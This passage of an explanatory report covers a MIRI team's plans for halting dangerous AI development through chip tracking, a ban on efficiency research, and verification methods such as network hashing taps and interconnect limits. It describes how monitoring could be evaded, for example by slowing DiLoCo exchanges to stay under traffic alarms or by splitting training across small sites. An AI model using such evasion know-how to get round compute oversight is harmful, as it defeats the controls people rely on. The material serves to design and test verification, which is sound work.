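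The team thinks inspectors could enforce the ban on research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Inspectors could interview them, protect whistleblowers and place auditors inside AI companies. They could also check the code for any reported training run against a list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done banned research.

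The ban on research into more efficient training is the weakest part of the plan, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they can count chips. Much of this research could also continue under the chip limits. The team cites early findings that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. It has not yet precisely defined the banned research or settled on a way to verify the ban.

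Epoch AI suggests that most of the efficiency gains may come from better training data. The team would treat at least some data work as restricted research, but ordinary software work also involves collecting and cleaning data, so an inspector might find it hard to tell which work is restricted.

### Could existing models become dangerous?

The draft mostly restricts training and lets people keep running existing models. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argued that this approach could fail if developers improved models through inference scaling, which means giving them more computing power while they answer questions. A model might use it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

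*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the argument by comparing models' test scores with the number of tokens (words or parts of words) they generated. The paper came from a MIRI fellowship project and does not necessarily reflect the team's views. Scores rose with more tokens, but the gains shrank and eventually stopped. Models with more training also scored higher at any given number of tokens.

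Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 25 times as much inference compute to get the same result. The project's main example implies a smaller increase. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed about 14 times as many tokens to match models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP (1.6 million versus 111,300). Either way, extra inference is only a partial substitute for training. The evidence comes mostly from science and mathematics tests, and it does not cover the case where a developer generates many answers and keeps the best.

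A bigger concern is that developers can use a model's best answers to train a better model, then repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether companies were doing this successfully. But the cost of running models at a given level of ability was falling about 73-fold a year, which made this training data much cheaper to generate. The project concludes that training limits are still useful but that this problem is unsolved.

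In November 2025, Scher and colleagues judged their plan technically sufficient "if implemented today". But they warned that once an AI system could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, because the system could find more efficient methods that made up for the limits on hardware.

It is unclear how close that point is. Scher and colleagues noted that some major technology companies said AI already wrote a substantial fraction of their code, and cited independent experts whose median forecasts for automating AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

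Writing code is only part of research, so the companies' statements do not show that AI has reached that point. But the earliest date in those forecasts is now little more than a year away, and governments would need time to negotiate an agreement and carry it out. The draft has no controls on running the strongest models, and an agreement signed now should probably include them.

Such controls would make it even more important to know where the chips are, but they would also be much more intrusive. Inspectors would have to check what people were using a model for, whereas under the current plan they mainly have to confirm that nobody is training a new one. The limit of 16 H100s would also be a problem, because that many chips have enough memory to run very large models. Someone could run a freely downloadable model on an unregistered cluster and use it for AI research.

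### What do outside critics say?

Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, has long described chip controls as a way to gain time. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview with Wiblin from the time of GPT-4, he expected that better algorithms would eventually let many more people train powerful models. Governments would then need defences, probably including more advanced AI systems of their own. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be much cheaper to carry out than to stop. Their research ban is partly meant to extend the time that chip controls provide.

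The most obvious objection is that governments may not agree to the plan, and the team concedes that neither the United States nor China was willing to sign such an agreement in 2025. It proposes starting with smaller steps, such as a joint declaration, crisis hotlines and confidential exchanges about large data centres. Some of these would be useful even if the full agreement never followed.

Critics also worry that the plan would give governments dangerous powers, since officials would track researchers and control access to computing. Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This assumes that somebody could control it, which the team thinks is unlikely with current methods. The argument is also weaker if superintelligence is still far off, because governments would gain the new powers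 immediately. The team suggests international oversight, narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards, but has not worked them out in detail.

Some critics who share the team's fears would slow AI development rather than halt it, and keep building somewhat stronger models under strict controls. They argue that these models could help researchers solve alignment, and that a ban on AI research would delay this work. They also doubt that a halt could last for decades, and one critic reports that similar regimes often collapsed in war games. The team answers that early human-level systems might be neither trustworthy nor controllable, so relying on them would be reckless. The choice depends mainly on whether a halt would last long enough for researchers to make enough progress on alignment without stronger models.

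The draft does not settle how a halt would end. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a record of successful alignment research over several years, broad agreement that the methods work, and better protection against misuse. They don't specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met, or how. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could presumably keep the restrictions in place after the other thought them unnecessary. A state that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own AI facilities, and it is hard to see how anyone could force a superpower to do that.

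## What work does the team want researchers to start first?

A government that wanted to halt AI development would need equipment and records that take years to build, so the MIRI team has published several lists of work to start early. Every list includes chip tracking, but most of the team's own research in 2026 is about how to check what chips are doing once inspectors have found them.

### Which preparations take longest?

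In 2024, Scher and Thiergart asked which verification methods governments could introduce quickly, given the political will, and which would need years of work first. Governments could send inspectors to data centres almost at once, for example. The table lists, in no order of importance, six measures that need an earlier start.

| Measure | Purpose | Lead time given in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processors beside AI chips | Enforce rules on what the chips do | 1–3 years for existing chips, 2–5 years for new ones |
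| A data centre that rival states both trust | Rerun samples of declared work | No figure, but possibly years of collaboration |
| Tracking and centralising existing chips | Find chips that cannot report on themselves | None |
| Tracking and centralising the chip supply chain | Prevent secret production | None |
| Inference-only chips | Let people run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
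| Strong security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Keep every copy in a known place | Possibly many years |

Tracking chips needs no new technology, which may be why it has no lead time. It still belongs on the list because tracking them takes more work as they change hands.

Scher and Thiergart suggested that the United States begin by closely tracking H100 resales throughout 2025. They also wanted large computing providers to report the locations of their data centres, with inspections to check the reports. They thought a 2023 executive order by President Biden might already require some of this, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. For small owners such as universities and start-ups, they proposed tax breaks for housing chips in large data centres. Governments could also offer these owners cheap computing so they would not need to buy chips.

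A more drastic option was for the United States to refuse by default to export AI chips to any country that was not a close ally. Fewer governments would then have to cooperate in a later agreement. Scher and Thiergart acknowledged that this might reduce American influence over AI in the excluded countries and speed up China's own chip production, and they did not know by how much. Faster Chinese production would seriously hurt this plan in particular, because new chips are easy to track only while few factories make them.

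At least one member of the team, Cankaya, now disagrees with part of the list and recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build advanced chips that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades on trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that this change is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya would instead have each state supply its own checking computers and accept a result only when both states' computers agreed. That could avoid one of the longer delays on the 2024 list, though the design is still a draft.

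### What would be hardest to undo?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and whether governments could recover from them. Barnett rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, but rates losing track of existing chips as only "difficult" to reverse.

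Barnett's recommendations to governments begin with tracking existing chips, although those ratings alone would put preventing a dangerous model ahead of it. The others are to keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chip use, follow AI capabilities, and pursue diplomacy, above all between the United States and China. Tracking may come first partly because governments can do it now without agreeing to limit AI, and Barnett expects the recommended measures to cost relatively little.

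Barnett proposes stricter rules for small buyers than the 2024 report did. Governments could limit direct sales to them and steer them towards renting chips remotely. New chips would also have a location mechanism that nobody could switch off, and would work only if their location could be verified. A fault in the reporting system could then stop legitimate work, so owners would probably resist the requirement.

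Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal. This is a reasonable argument for light precautions such as reporting rules, but a weaker one for restricting sales, because the same uncertainty could justify almost any precaution. A better estimate of how many chips governments would fail to find would help determine how much restriction is worthwhile.

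### How does the research agenda treat chips?

Barnett and Scher organised their 2025 agenda around four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They prefer the first, Off Switch and Halt. In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI development worldwide. Under Light-Touch, governments leave AI companies largely alone, much as they did when the agenda appeared. Under Threat of Sabotage, states hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them.

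| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These risk ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. Their low ratings for the Off Switch and Halt depend on governments managing to carry it out, which they acknowledge would be difficult.

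The agenda stars especially important questions, which together with their sub-questions cover about 40 percent of the projects. The part on chips opens with "Where is the compute?", which has no star. Under it, Barnett and Scher ask where the largest AI data centres are, how many chips governments could not quickly locate, and what to do about chips in sensitive military sites. They star the questions of which chips governments would need to monitor during a halt and how to monitor the chips they already know about. They also ask what rewards or penalties would bring more chips into a central scheme.

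The team does not explain why locating chips has no star. One possible reason is that this work depends more on government records and intelligence than on new research. The team does star winning support from decision-makers, which it calls "the most difficult hurdle" to building an Off Switch.

Some of this work would be useful even if governments never agreed to a halt. Barnett and Scher list monitoring known chips as relevant to the US National Project and Threat of Sabotage scenarios too. Threats of sabotage can restrain a rival only if states can see each other's AI projects, so their agenda also includes the question of how long a state would need to build a secret data centre.

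### Has the team worked on finding chips or checking them?

The team's recent research has mostly been about checking how chips are used. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis wrote in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (July 2025) that "beyond tracking hardware, controlling its actual use is paramount." MIRI describes three of the team's six papers at a 2026 workshop as presenting methods for verifying chip use. These methods are detecting training from signs such as a chip's power and memory use, recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and reproducing a model's output exactly on different hardware. None of the nine posts MIRI lists from the team's blog between April and September 2026 is mainly about locating existing chips.

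The closest work is on distributed training. MIRI reports the workshop paper's finding that someone could do a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware, split into sites too small to trigger monitoring. This is a strong argument for tracking chips, but it gives inspectors no method for finding them.

Engineers have good reasons to concentrate on checking. The equipment may take years to develop, and governments are better placed than a nonprofit to search for chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also describes the hardware mechanisms in policy proposals as "largely unexamined from an engineering perspective". But equipment in a declared data centre cannot monitor a chip that nobody has found. The team's estimate of how many chips would stay hidden is among the least certain numbers in the plan, and making it more precise would probably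 take far less work than building a new verification system.

### How would inspectors check what chips are doing?

In Cankaya's June 2026 design, each tap on a data centre's network cables converts the traffic into hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. Only the hashes leave the building. Inspectors later choose some of them at random, and the owner must give the matching data to a sealed set of on-site computers, which repeat the calculation.

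Random sampling keeps the cost down by limiting how many records inspectors have to check. If 1 percent of the records were false, 300 reliable checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1 percent were false, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. These numbers stay the same however large the data centre is. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Cankaya also wants it to be ready to install within weeks or months.

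A mismatch would not prove that anyone had cheated, since a software error or a cosmic ray could also cause one. The two governments would need to agree on how to investigate mismatches, and Cankaya leaves the method open. The design also depends on guards controlling who enters the site.

A simpler method is to limit how fast groups of chips can send data to each other, which hampers training far more than inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each, in a project that Scher supervised. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes and generating images sent up to 700 kilobytes. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte (1,000 kilobytes) a second.

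They then tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a distributed training method, by having the machines exchange results every 500 training steps instead of after each one. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still caused spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which revealed the training.

A cheat who sent data more slowly might succeed with a small model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also set an alarm for traffic above 2 gigabytes an hour, but a cheat could stay within both limits by spreading the 100 gigabytes evenly over about 50 hours. Large models would be much harder to train this way. DeepSeek-R1 has 84 times as many parameters as the model in the test, so the same number of exchanges would take almost six months, and a full training run would probably need many more exchanges.

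The prototype has other weaknesses. Its monitoring software runs on the inspected company's own machines, so the company could easily falsify the results. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also leave open whether the limits would stop reinforcement learning, a kind of training that consists largely of running the model and needs less communication. Even a secure version could only distinguish training from inference. Cankaya's more ambitious system aims to show which model ran and what people used it for. Governments would need that information if existing models became dangerous.

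### What could a new researcher work on?

The first next step Sarbakysh and Moskvin list is to repeat their test on more realistic hardware, and the second is to make more serious attempts to defeat the limits. Their setup is public, and the work would suit someone who knows distributed training and network security and has access to newer chips with faster connections. It would be useful to find out how large a model a cheater could train in a year without exceeding the limits.

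Electrical engineers could work on blocking hidden channels, such as radio or power lines, that a data centre's owner might use to get data past Cankaya's taps. Cankaya wants them to build and test jammers that drown out such signals, and describes the parts as "basically household electronics". Mass-producible power-line filters are a harder problem, because workers assemble and test today's high-security filters mostly by hand.

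A researcher more interested in finding chips may do best to start with Barnett and Scher's question of how many chips governments could not quickly locate. They could combine sales figures, customs records and smuggling cases, as Epoch AI did for China, then estimate how many chips each search method would miss. The work requires statistics and knowledge of supply chains but no laboratory. Data on how quickly old chips fail would also help, but data centre operators may not want to share it.

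Lawyers and policy researchers could start with protections for whistleblowers, which MIRI calls easy to implement without any technical research.

Cankaya thinks a shortage of people and the lack of a shared vision are holding back research on verification. In September 2026, MIRI published advice for newcomers with two reading lists, one on how to do research and one on earlier work in the field. The advice covers the first couple of dozen hours of study after an introductory course. MIRI prepared the lists for a fellowship it ran that summer, and it does not plan to run another soon. New researchers can still contact the team, but many will have to look elsewhere for a paid place to start.
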